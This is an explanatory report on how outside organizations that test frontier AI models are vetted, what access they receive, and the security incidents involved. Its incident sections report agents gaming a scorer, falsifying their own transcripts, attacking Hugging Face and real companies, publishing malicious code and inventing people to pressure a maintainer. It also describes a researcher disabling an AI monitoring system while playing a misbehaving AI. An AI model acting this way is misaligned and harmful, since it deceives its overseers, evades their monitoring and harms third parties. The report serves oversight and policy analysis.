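# Accreditation and security requirements for organizations that test frontier AI models

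## Who tests frontier models from outside, and what vetting them means

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its developer, the company that trains it, tests it before release to find out, for example, whether it could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Developers also let outside organizations do some of this work. An evaluator is an outside organization that tests a model or examines the developer's safety practices. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, by the nonprofit METR, lists past evaluations going back to March 2023, when METR examined GPT-4 and Claude in partnership with their developers.

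Some outside evaluators have the same access as any paying customer. Others test unreleased models with the safety filters off, or read the developer's internal records at its offices. Vetting is the check on an evaluator before it gets any of this access. For now, the developer usually does this informally, by choosing whom to let in and on what terms. Medical laboratories and defence contractors, by contrast, have to satisfy someone other than their customers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of large developers, acknowledges that few outside organizations can test frontier models rigorously and securely, and that the field has no technical standards for testing frontier capabilities.

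### The evaluators

Governments run some of the organizations that test frontier models from outside. The UK's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, started building its testing team in November 2023. Its American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also began as an AI Safety Institute. The two agreed early on to test models jointly. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes what testing involves day to day. Staff put large sets of questions to the model and grade the answers automatically. They also give it tasks to carry out as an agent, such as finding a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. Domain experts probe the model by hand, and in some trials people attempt a task with the model's help while others use only an internet search. Government testers can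 also draw on national security information that private evaluators lack.

Most of the specialist groups outside government are nonprofits. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures what models can do on their own and whether a developer could lose control of them. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. Transluce studies model behaviour and builds tools for analysing it, and SecureBio works on biological risks.

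Commercial firms began testing frontier models more recently. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, as one of four assessors, alongside Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names the consulting firm Accenture alongside METR and SecureBio. The big audit firms are obvious candidates to follow, since they already sign opinions on other companies' security controls.

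Developers want different things from outside testers. The Frontier Model Forum calls the work confirmation when the tester checks whether the developer's own tests were sound and support its conclusions, robustness when the tester applies its own methods, and supplementation when the developer needs extra staff or rare expertise. An organization can be good at one of these jobs and bad at another, so any vetting system must specify which job it covers.

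### What a developer may hand over

An evaluator that uses only a model's public interface does not need anyone's permission. In 2025, METR tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen this way, without either company's involvement. Such an evaluator needs little vetting because it has the same access as any other user.

Safeguards-off access is the use of a model without the filters and refusals that ordinary users meet. Evaluators ask for it because a refusal is poor evidence of inability. A model that declines to discuss a pathogen may know a great deal about it. Getting a model to show the full extent of an ability is called elicitation, and the AI Security Institute counts breaking through safeguards among its elicitation techniques. Safeguards-off access spares evaluators that work, but it would also spare anyone who stole their login, which makes the login worth stealing.

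Evaluators may also read the model's raw reasoning, the text it produces while working through a problem. Ordinary users often see only a summary of this text. Evaluators can look through it for signs that the model recognized a test or planned to cheat on it.

Outside reviewers can also be given access to private documents. When METR reviewed a section of an Anthropic risk report in 2026, it saw five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) indicates, where possible, which conclusions this private evidence shaped.

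Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone who copies them has the model, and the developer cannot take it back. Evaluators can do a great deal without a copy. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI offers its assessors access to checkpoints (saved states of a model during training), source code, training data and monitoring systems, as each assessment requires. METR's access includes sampling from checkpoints, which means running them and studying their outputs.

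The last possibility is an embedded evaluator, who works inside the developer with access close to that of senior staff, at least in principle. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why an evaluator would want this. A test of the finished model shortly before release comes too late for harm that arises while the developer is using the model internally. It also leaves out the monitors and procedures around the model, on which much of the risk depends. The model may also be able to detect that it is being tested.

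Practice so far is more modest than the definition. Anthropic calls its arrangement with METR "employee-like", and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR staff received company equipment and workspace. But Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) pointed out that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models during an 11-week study of Anthropic that ended in October 2026. At OpenAI, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside the company for four months under "scoped rules of access", and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety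 program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the pilot appeared much more restrictive. The term "embedded" is therefore used loosely and doesn't indicate much about what an evaluator can see.

### A worked example: METR's Frontier Risk Report

The most ambitious outside assessment of the first half of 2026 covered four developers at once. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR had announced the idea of assessing each company as a whole, instead of one model at a time, and combining the results into a public statement about the industry.

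Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot, which began in February 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company provided access to its most capable internal model or models, including raw chains of thought. Each also shared non-public information about the models' capabilities, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast its AI was progressing. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission, and how hard it would be to shut down.

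The assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR ran its own tests on the models, including eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. It also used information from the companies and incidents they had reported to it privately. More evidence came from a separate project that an Anthropic employee had initiated. METR reported in March that one of its researchers had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and had found several new vulnerabilities. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that the researcher, playing the role of a misbehaving AI, disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. If the monitors had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, they would have caught the attempt almost immediately.

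METR then wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its non-public facts the public report could include. A week before the planned publication date, METR sent all four a draft, stating that it was giving notice and not seeking approval, and made small changes in response to comments. It published the report on 19 May, nine weeks after the window closed. It concluded that agents in February and March plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust.

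Under the pilot's terms, the companies could not veto the report as a whole. Each could leave silently, for any reason, until it approved non-public information for inclusion, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company started and dropped out. Each could also redact or anonymize anything non-public about itself. METR disclosed a redaction only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some colourful supporting detail was removed without a note.

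METR also acknowledged a softer pressure from its dependence on good working relationships with these companies. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, sometimes held back unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and avoided inviting comparisons between the four companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and its openness about the terms counts in its favour, but it said the pilot could not provide robust accountability.

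The terms were different for the 11-week study at Anthropic later that year. METR had an explicit right to say whether Anthropic had used its redaction rights and whether findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR used that right in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reporting that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. Deeper access had led to a report whose basis outsiders were less able to check. Readers of such a report have to trust the evaluator, so it matters much more who the evaluator is.

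### Competence, independence and security

No public authority had to approve METR before any of this. The developers decided that it was good enough, and their decision combined three judgments that vetting has to keep separate.

Competence is the ability to measure a model correctly, and frontier models are easy to underestimate or overestimate. An evaluator that prompts poorly or gives the model poor tools will find less capability than a determined user would. One that tunes its method on the same tasks it later uses for scoring will overestimate the model, which is why the AI Security Institute keeps the two sets of tasks separate. The institute also acknowledges that it has a long way to go before it can claim to measure the most a model can do. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching steps to complete them, or to appear to, so evaluators also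 need to recognize when a high score is fake.

An evaluator is independent if it has no interests that could bias its findings. For Anthropic, this means that the evaluator holds no equity in the company it evaluates and does not depend on it financially or operationally. The open letter in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories, calls for developers not to own or govern the evaluator, for the two to have no other significant business together, and for payment not to depend on the result. These conditions allow developers to pay evaluators. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture to embed evaluators but says pooled or government money would be better. METR takes no payment for its evaluations but accepts free use of the models.

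Security is a tester's ability to protect what the developer hands over. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes how one small organization does this. Each unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. Only the researchers evaluating a model can see its output. New staff undergo background checks and a mock interrogation in which a colleague tries to get secrets out of them. Staff must log in from an approved device with a physical key or its equivalent.

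An organization can have any one of these qualities without the others. A developer's own test team is competent and works behind the company's defences, but it is not independent. A new charity with no industry money may be independent but have never run a test, and it may keep its files in an ordinary cloud account. A defence contractor may guard its buildings well but know nothing about language models, and it may not be independent because it hopes to sell to the developer.

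Real evaluators have both strengths and weaknesses, which a single grade of "approved" would hide. Few can match METR's record of testing, yet METR (2026) disclosed two security near-misses that spring, a stolen access key and an internal endpoint left exposed by mistake. Goodfire has rare technical skill, but OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for its findings, and Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work. One could still defend choosing either.

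### Five forms of vetting

Other fields have formal ways of checking an organization before trusting it. Five of these methods come up repeatedly in proposals for AI, and people often use their names interchangeably.

| Form | Who decides | What they examine | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | An authoritative body, often one with government recognition | Competence to do a stated kind of testing or assessment | The organization can usually go on working, but customers or laws that require accredited results will reject its reports |
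| Certification | A third party, usually a commercial certifier | Whether a product, person or management system meets a written standard | No certificate; each buyer decides how much that matters |
| Clearance | A government | Whether it can trust a person or company with classified information, foreign ties included | No access to classified information |
| Registration | A government regulator | Whether the organization meets the legal conditions for possessing a dangerous material or doing a regulated activity | Going ahead anyway is an offence |
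| Attestation | An auditor, whom the organization hires | The organization's own description of its controls | No pass mark; the auditor signs an unfavourable opinion and readers draw their own conclusions |

People often confuse accreditation with certification. A certifier checks whether a laboratory's management system meets the relevant standard, while an accreditor checks whether the laboratory can produce correct results, usually by watching it work. A laboratory can follow its procedures exactly and still use a bad method, which certification of its management system would not reveal.

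Attestation is weaker than it sounds. In a SOC 2 report, the common form for technology companies, an auditor gives an opinion on controls that the company itself has described. A Type I report covers the design of those controls on a single date; a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. METR refers to its "SOC 2 Type I certification", as many companies do, but what it has is an attestation, and it had it before both of the near-misses. That does not make the report worthless. It was never a finding that nobody could get in. (OpenAI and Apollo Research use the word for something else again: Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.)

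Clearance and registration differ from other forms of vetting because a government can refuse them and enforce the refusal. A clearance authority mostly examines loyalty and vulnerability to pressure, including "foreign ownership, control or influence", which means ties to foreign owners, funders or managers that might give another state power over the company. A regulator that registers laboratories starts with the material and checks who has it, where it is kept and how it is physically secured.

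None of the five establishes all three qualities. Accreditation comes closest to establishing competence and usually includes some test of impartiality. Clearance and registration deal mainly with security. A company could hold a clearance, a clean SOC 2 report and many certificates and still be unable to tell a weak model from a strong one that refused to attempt the tasks.

The AI Security Institute judged the science too young for evaluations to certify a model as safe. This difficulty is peculiar to AI, and it would also affect accreditors, who cannot easily judge whether a laboratory measures well until there is some agreement on what measuring well means.

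### Three test cases

Three invented organizations make it easier to see where each form of vetting helps.

The small nonprofit has six staff of several nationalities and is very good at elicitation. It tests an unreleased model remotely, from its own office, with the safeguards off. The developer keeps the weights, but the nonprofit has the login, the transcripts of everything the model produced, and the knowledge that the model exists. Rules like METR's, under which only the people on an evaluation may see its output, do little to limit access here because nearly all six staff work on the evaluation. A testing accreditor would not be concerned about the staff's nationalities, but a clearance authority would look at them first.

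The audit firm is large and holds most of the credentials a client could ask for, but it has never measured a model's abilities. It could do part of what the Frontier Model Forum calls confirmation, such as checking that a developer ran the tests its policy requires and kept proper records. It would struggle to judge whether those tests were any good, since the Forum expects reviewers of methods to know both evaluation science and the particular risk. It also probably sells other services to companies like the one it is examining. Of the three, it would pass most existing forms of vetting most easily, which is a reason to be somewhat suspicious of that vetting.

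The embedded specialist sends people to work for weeks on a developer's machines. The security of its office matters less than it does for the nonprofit, because the files should never reach it. Its people matter more, and so does the developer's control over the working conditions. The developer grants the access, supplies the equipment and can redact the report. The closest real counterpart is the METR researcher who spent three weeks getting past Anthropic's monitors. By the end, that researcher knew several ways through a frontier developer's defences, and rules about laptops can't prevent a person from leaving with that knowledge.

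## What can go wrong when outsiders are given access

One risk of giving outsiders access is that researchers leave with what they have learned. A thief could also steal the evaluator's login, or the model's weights if the evaluator holds a copy. The evaluator could leak trade secrets or dangerous test results, such as a transcript in which an unfiltered model gives correct help with a pathogen. A member of the evaluator's staff could misuse legitimate access. The model, working as an agent in a test, could gain access to computers unrelated to the test.

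These dangers call for different defences. A background check can reduce the risk from a dishonest employee, but not from an AI agent with an open internet connection. In the cases that became public in 2026, agents did most of the harm to third parties. Experts who had tried to list the dangers beforehand had mostly considered theft and accidents.

### What the experts expected

In late 2025 the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, brought together evaluators, developers and cybersecurity specialists to map the security risks of outside testing. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) describe seven risks in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, and add weaponization as a possible outcome because an attacker who obtains a model may then use it.

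| Risk | What happens | The paper's example |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | An adversary gets a working copy, by taking the weights or by training an imitation on the model's answers (distillation) | OpenAI's statement that the Chinese developer DeepSeek may have distilled its models |
| Capability reconstruction | An adversary learns enough about the training process to build something similar | A former Google employee whom US prosecutors charged with stealing secrets about AI data centres |
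| Model manipulation | An adversary alters the model itself, for example by poisoning its data or changing its safety controls | WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | An adversary gets past the safeguards without changing the model | EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that could leak private files |
| Credential compromise | An adversary uses someone else's login | The theft of access tokens from Drift, a chatbot that many Salesforce customers had connected to their data |
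| Accidental exposure | Sensitive material gets out by mistake | The leak of Meta's LLaMA model in 2023 |
| Access persistence | Access stays live after the authorized period and someone exploits it | A contractor's unprotected folder of guidance for fine-tuning Anthropic's models |
| Weaponization (outcome) | An adversary uses the model to do real harm | A criminal who used Claude in attacks on at least 17 organizations |

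The list is based on expert judgement. RUSI held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and heard from 39 experts in all, some of whom also reviewed drafts. Google supported the project. Hurel and colleagues considered only closed models and private evaluators, not government regulators. They acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical, that companies disclose few incidents, and that the examples they give do not necessarily come from outside evaluations.

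Most of the examples don't involve evaluators. WormGPT's maker started from an open model that anyone could download. The contractor's folder was misconfigured, which isn't an example of someone keeping access longer than they needed it. The LLaMA leak is the closest to a leak by an evaluator, because Meta had given the model to approved outside researchers and the full weights then appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. An evaluator that reaches a model only through an interface could not cause a leak like that. The taxonomy is a reasonable checklist of what to guard against, but it can't be used to estimate how often these problems occur.

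Hurel and colleagues distinguish deliberate exploitation, unintentional compromise and misbehaviour by the model, and concentrate on the first two. None of their categories fits an agent that breaks into a stranger's computers because it is trying to pass a test. The paper came out in May 2026, and by the end of July such break-ins had happened several times.

### Theft and exposure at METR

METR published an unusually frank account of its two near-misses in August 2026. To follow it, one needs to know how METR sorts its data. It uses four categories, from least to most sensitive:

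1. Published material, such as released transcripts and results.
2. Generic model access, meaning unpublished results and outputs from public models, along with the keys to those models.
3. Sensitive model access, meaning outputs from private models or ones that include hidden reasoning, along with keys to hidden reasoning, unreleased models and models without their safeguards.
4. Highly sensitive information, such as a developer's architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents.

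METR keeps the last two categories behind information barriers and is less strict with the others, so that researchers can work quickly on ordinary tasks.

In March 2026 attackers stole an API key, a long password that software uses to log in to a model, from a cloud server that one researcher ran personally. A fault had left the server open to the public internet for several days. Over three weeks the attackers used about $600,000 worth of model time. The key worked only for public models, and the researcher had no access to anything in the two sensitive categories.

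METR lost no money because the developer had granted the credits for free, but this also meant there was no bill to check, which is partly why METR took so long to notice the extra usage. The developer's system also had no way to cap spending on such a key. METR routinely runs very large tests, and its staff had grown used to odd errors from overloaded accounts. When they realized that the extra usage did not come from any evaluation, they revoked the researcher's access, replaced the credentials and told the developer. METR then tightened its rules on keeping credentials on outside machines, set up a security review for researchers who want to put an application on the public internet, and added spending alerts where it could.

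In early May, someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it. The hackers seemed to be after money and may have wanted access to frontier models. METR saw them methodically probing its public systems, with heavy use of AI agents. During the same period, a bug in METR's public transcript viewer made unpublished evaluation data accessible. The database behind the viewer was supposed to hold only results from public models, but it also contained some sensitive model data.

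METR took the faulty service down after the warning about the hackers, then put it back up a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent security researcher later found and reported the bug, and METR paid a bounty. The hackers had interacted with the service incidentally, but METR and its security consultant, Calif, found no indication that they had discovered the bug or taken any non-public data.

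This finding is plausible, but it depends on METR's own records, and METR later began logging more of its database queries. METR also showed the post to several of the AI companies it works with and made minor wording changes. Still, an organization intent on protecting its reputation would probably have left out that it put the faulty service back up.

METR has since separated its public applications from its internal systems, shut down old infrastructure, made its credentials expire sooner, and begun monitoring for unusual use of keys. It has hired a security lead and plans to hire a full-time security engineer. The timing of these hires shows how few people may be working on security at a leading evaluator.

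In March the barriers between categories worked, so the thieves got only a key to models that anyone can buy. In May sensitive data had already crossed the barrier before anyone attacked. The three weeks are more worrying than the $600,000, because a stranger could have used an unreleased model, or one without safeguards, for that long if the stolen key had given access to it.

### What the attestation could have caught

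METR already had its SOC 2 Type I report at the time of the theft. In February 2026, a month earlier, it had also published a description of those controls. METR assigns information to six confidentiality levels, from public to internally siloed, and staff put the level before the name of each document and chat channel. The levels also apply to information about relationships with developers, policy work and funding. Staff cannot share unmarked documents outside the organization. METR also warns them about easy mistakes, such as putting sensitive names in calendar entries, which appear on the screens outside meeting rooms, and betting on public prediction markets.

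METR's technical controls are fairly conventional. It manages its computers centrally and allows only approved programs to run on them. It requires a login for its internal network and a separate token for each request to a model. It gathers logs from most of its platforms in one place and escalates alerts not resolved within 12 hours. Outside experts advise it, and it tests or audits its security at least once a year.

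The attestation had some value, because an auditor reviewing a design like this can spot large omissions, such as shared passwords or no procedure for closing the accounts of people who leave. The auditor can also check whether barriers between categories of data exist, and those barriers limited the damage in March.

An audit would have caught little of what went wrong. The server in the March theft was a personal one, outside the systems METR managed. A careful auditor might have asked what the rules were for such machines, and METR's later decision to clarify them suggests they were unclear. But a researcher can still forget a clear rule. In May the design was sound on paper, but one database had the wrong contents, and someone would have had to look inside it to find the error.

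A Type II report, which tests controls in operation, would have been more likely to reveal the problem in the March theft, since three weeks of unnoticed use is good evidence that monitoring was failing. It might still not have revealed the May bug. METR learned of its problems from a jump in usage, a tip-off and a stranger's bug report. Anyone vetting an evaluator could ask who watches the usage figures, whether outsiders regularly test the systems by attacking them, and how someone who finds a security flaw can report it.

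### A restricted model reached through a contractor

The closest reported case to the theft of an evaluator's access involved Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only for limited testing. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that a small group in a private online forum gained access on the day Anthropic announced the release, using the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group then used Mythos regularly, though reportedly not for hacking. Bloomberg's account relied on an unnamed person, but screenshots and a live demonstration supported it.

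Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through "one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no indication that the activity went beyond the vendor. According to Fortune (2026), the group still had access when the story appeared, about two weeks after the release. The group also used information about Anthropic's past practices from an earlier leak at Mercor, an AI training startup.

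If the reports are right, this was misuse by an insider. The login was genuine and the contractor's worker was entitled to it, so a strong password would have made no difference. Restricting logins to approved devices might have helped, as might monitoring for use that didn't match assigned work. A background check would probably have found nothing, because joining a forum of AI enthusiasts is not a warning sign.

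The Mercor detail also matters because information about how a company usually arranges its systems apparently helped outsiders find a restricted model, even though it looks harmless and few people would call it a trade secret. METR's list of easy mistakes similarly warns staff against confirming that they lack access to something, since enough denials reveal what they do have.

Leaks of this kind become more likely as evaluators see more. After the break-in at Hugging Face, described below, METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of raw model reasoning. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only 30 such passages in the public version, and METR paraphrased others. METR therefore holds material that OpenAI considers worth protecting from competitors. Transcripts of hacking tests can also contain real passwords when a test has gone wrong. *Addressing Recent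 Incidents*, by Irregular, a firm that runs such tests for developers, recommends agreeing in advance on how to share these transcripts.

### When the tested model breaks in

Evaluators test an agent's hacking skills by giving it a target and telling it to attack. If the test environment isn't fully isolated, the agent may attack a real system. In the best-documented case, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents were taking part in an internal OpenAI evaluation, so no outside evaluator caused the incident. OpenAI (2026) disclosed it on 21 July and invited outsiders to study the agents' behaviour.

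METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents exploit software flaws to capture a hidden "flag". Faults in the benchmark made some tasks impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and on 8 July one of them started a message board that others soon found. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

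The agents quickly worked out how to produce the right flags, but they believed the scoring system would check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained improperly. OpenAI had apparently not switched on such a check, but this belief led the agents to look for a way to deceive the scorer. By 11 July about 700 agents were attacking Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked. They also researched how to falsify their own transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained falsified entries, all on a small scale.

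Two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident. The roughly 1,300 transcripts were so long that the investigators delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which METR calls often unreliable. The agreed scope excluded similar incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the quality of OpenAI's response. The investigation is therefore strong on what the agents being tested did and why, but provides little information about how well OpenAI had secured its tests.

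Outside evaluators soon reported incidents too. On 28 July the security team of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces this to a test of seven models on simulated computer networks. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused to accept it. AISI found no resulting real-world harm but said that several cases had come close to causing it.

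AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, to match what a real attacker would have, so they did not escape from anything. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Both choices were common practice. Some prompts contained errors that made the task look impossible within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in some correctly configured runs. AISI had accepted the risk with earlier models and admits that it did not revisit that decision quickly enough. Nobody was monitoring the test as it ran, and the activity had begun on 25 July, three days before the alert. AISI stopped everything within an hour of discovering it.

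AISI, Britain's main government evaluator, has its own security team and would have passed almost any vetting scheme. It paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and resumed most of its work around the start of October. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists tighter internet controls, live monitoring and new rules for designing tests, which AISI put in place with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. Making these changes delayed its most important cyber testing by about two months.

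Irregular made an error that was easier to prevent. The attack on Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs for signs that Claude had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents across six runs, all involving Irregular's test environment. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but Irregular's machines were online and neither company had realized.

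In one test, Claude Opus 4.7 had to attack a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. In four runs, Claude broke into the real company, and it reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In all four, it eventually recognized that the target was real but continued. In a different test, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model compromised another company's application but stopped on its own when it concluded that the target was real. None of the victims Anthropic managed to contact had noticed the break-ins.

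In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that its original search had missed, and widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, compared with one in 12 in AISI's test. The set-ups were very different, so these rates are little help in judging which evaluator was more careful. But the difference suggests that a particular test can be dangerous even when the average rate across all tests is low.

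Irregular says the problem occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. It typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete a round of tests. Monitoring is also hard because the logs of a hacking test are full of attacks that belong to the test, and ordinary security tools flag those too. These difficulties are real, but they don't explain the basic mistake of telling the model that the machines were offline without first checking.

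Responsibility for that check was split between Anthropic and Irregular. Anthropic describes a misunderstanding between the two companies, and is making its fixes as if the fault were entirely its own. An inspector who visited only one of them might have missed the problem, because it arose from the difference between Anthropic's instructions and Irregular's set-up. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contrasts this with the case of AISI, which had opened the connection deliberately. A written statement of what the agent can reach, agreed by both sides and tested before each run, would have helped at Irregular, whereas AISI needed to reconsider its decision.

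Other clients of Irregular had the same problem. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had reached the public internet in a similar test after being told they had no access. Meta also confirmed an incident. Irregular declined to go into details when asked whether any other clients were affected (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). It called the three developers' cases "the exact same evaluation-environment issue".

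Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026 in which agents probed the research group's site and impersonated staff. The agents accessed no private data. The events involved Trajectory Labs and took place during an outside evaluation of alignment, so rules written only for hacking tests would not have covered them.

### How much risk an evaluator adds

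Some of these incidents originated with developers, so it would be unfair to hold them all against evaluators. The Google employee in RUSI's table was an insider at a developer, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's own tests. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) found agents trying to hack public data providers, including an Australian government website, in May and June, and linked at least some of the activity to OpenAI's agents. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026) presented agent incidents as a pattern across the industry. Some threats need no privileged access. The distillation that OpenAI suspected would have gone through its public interface, and the criminal who used Claude to attack 17 organizations also had ordinary public access.

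No one yet knows whether evaluators have more breaches than developers for a given amount of testing, because companies choose whether to publish incidents and there is no common reporting scheme. Many of the evaluators' failures are known because METR and AISI wrote them up in detail, so a comparison based on published incidents would penalize them for disclosing.

The risk an outside evaluator adds depends on the kind of access it gets. If the weights stay with the developer, an evaluator adds almost nothing to the risk of losing them. Trade secrets already circulate among a developer's staff, so telling six more people increases the risk of a leak somewhat, and more if those people also work with the developer's competitors. Logins add more risk because each one gives attackers another organization to try, often with a much smaller security team than the developer's. The hackers who probed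 METR in May may have been looking for such a login.

The risk that an agent escapes during testing is harder to attribute to outside access. Developers test unfiltered agents with or without outside help, so much of this risk would exist anyway. An outside evaluator can increase it by running a badly contained test, or by repeating one mistake for several clients, as Irregular did for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Outside evaluators can also reduce the risk. METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitors and found weaknesses that Anthropic could then fix.

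The three invented organizations add different risks. The small nonprofit adds risk mainly through its login to a model without safeguards, so the developer needs to monitor its usage from the first day. If the nonprofit tests agents, the developer also needs to know what those agents can reach. The audit firm mostly holds documents, and its credentials are reasonably well suited to that risk. The embedded specialist works on the developer's own machines, which gives a thief few new ways in.

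## What laws, agreements and pledges now ask of evaluators

Most of the rules on outside testing apply to developers. A developer promises, or has to show, that someone suitable has tested its model, and it usually decides who is suitable. An evaluator that loses a login or leaks a transcript may breach its contract with the developer, but it rarely breaks a rule written for evaluators. The European Union has published fairly detailed criteria for evaluators. In the United States, six large companies have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, but there is no public definition of who counts as one.

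### The European Union's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a Code of Practice published in July 2025. The experts who led the drafting of these rules assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow them.

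Signing the Code is voluntary. Signatories can rely on it to show that they comply with the Act, while developers that don't sign must satisfy the Commission in some other way. In 2025 Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models, and thought it might shape expectations elsewhere.

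Signatories must have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models, in addition to testing the models themselves. An evaluator is adequately qualified if it meets three conditions:

1. It has significant expertise in the risk in question, and is technically skilled and experienced in evaluating models.
2. It has appropriate information security protocols, both internal and external.
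3. It has agreed to protect commercially confidential information, if it needs access to any.

The first condition requires competence in the specific risk being tested, so a group that is good at testing models for hacking ability does not automatically qualify to test for biological weapons risks. The invented audit firm would fail this condition because it has never measured a model's abilities. The small nonprofit would probably meet it for the risks it knows.

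The chapter also gives three examples of what qualifies the people on an evaluation team, whether or not they work for the developer: a PhD, recognized publications or equivalent experience relevant to the risk; having designed an evaluation method that is published and either peer-reviewed or widely used; and three years of relevant work, with allowances for fields too new for anyone to have that much. These are reasonable signs of ability, but a team with several PhDs can still prompt a model badly and underestimate what it can do. The chapter addresses this separately by requiring elicitation at least as good as the relevant attackers could manage, and it makes the developer responsible for ensuring that.

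The security condition is much vaguer. It requires only "appropriate" security from the evaluator, whereas a developer must keep a register of every stored copy of its own unreleased weights, encrypt them to a stated strength and review who has access at least every six months. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), which compares how developers use outside testers, overstates the evaluator's condition as a duty to follow "strict" security and confidentiality protocols. METR would probably have met the condition in March 2026, even though thieves were using one of its keys at the time.

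None of the three conditions covers independence. Although the evaluators are called "independent external evaluators", the list does not mention payment, shareholdings or other business between the developer and the evaluator. The developer must explain its choice of evaluator in the report it sends to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The AI Office can object to the choice, but nobody approves the evaluator beforehand.

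### When a developer may go without an outside evaluator

Under one of the Code's two exceptions, a developer does not need an external evaluator if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question. The new model must score no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin, on quick benchmarks of general ability and of the relevant dangerous ability. The developer must also know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk.

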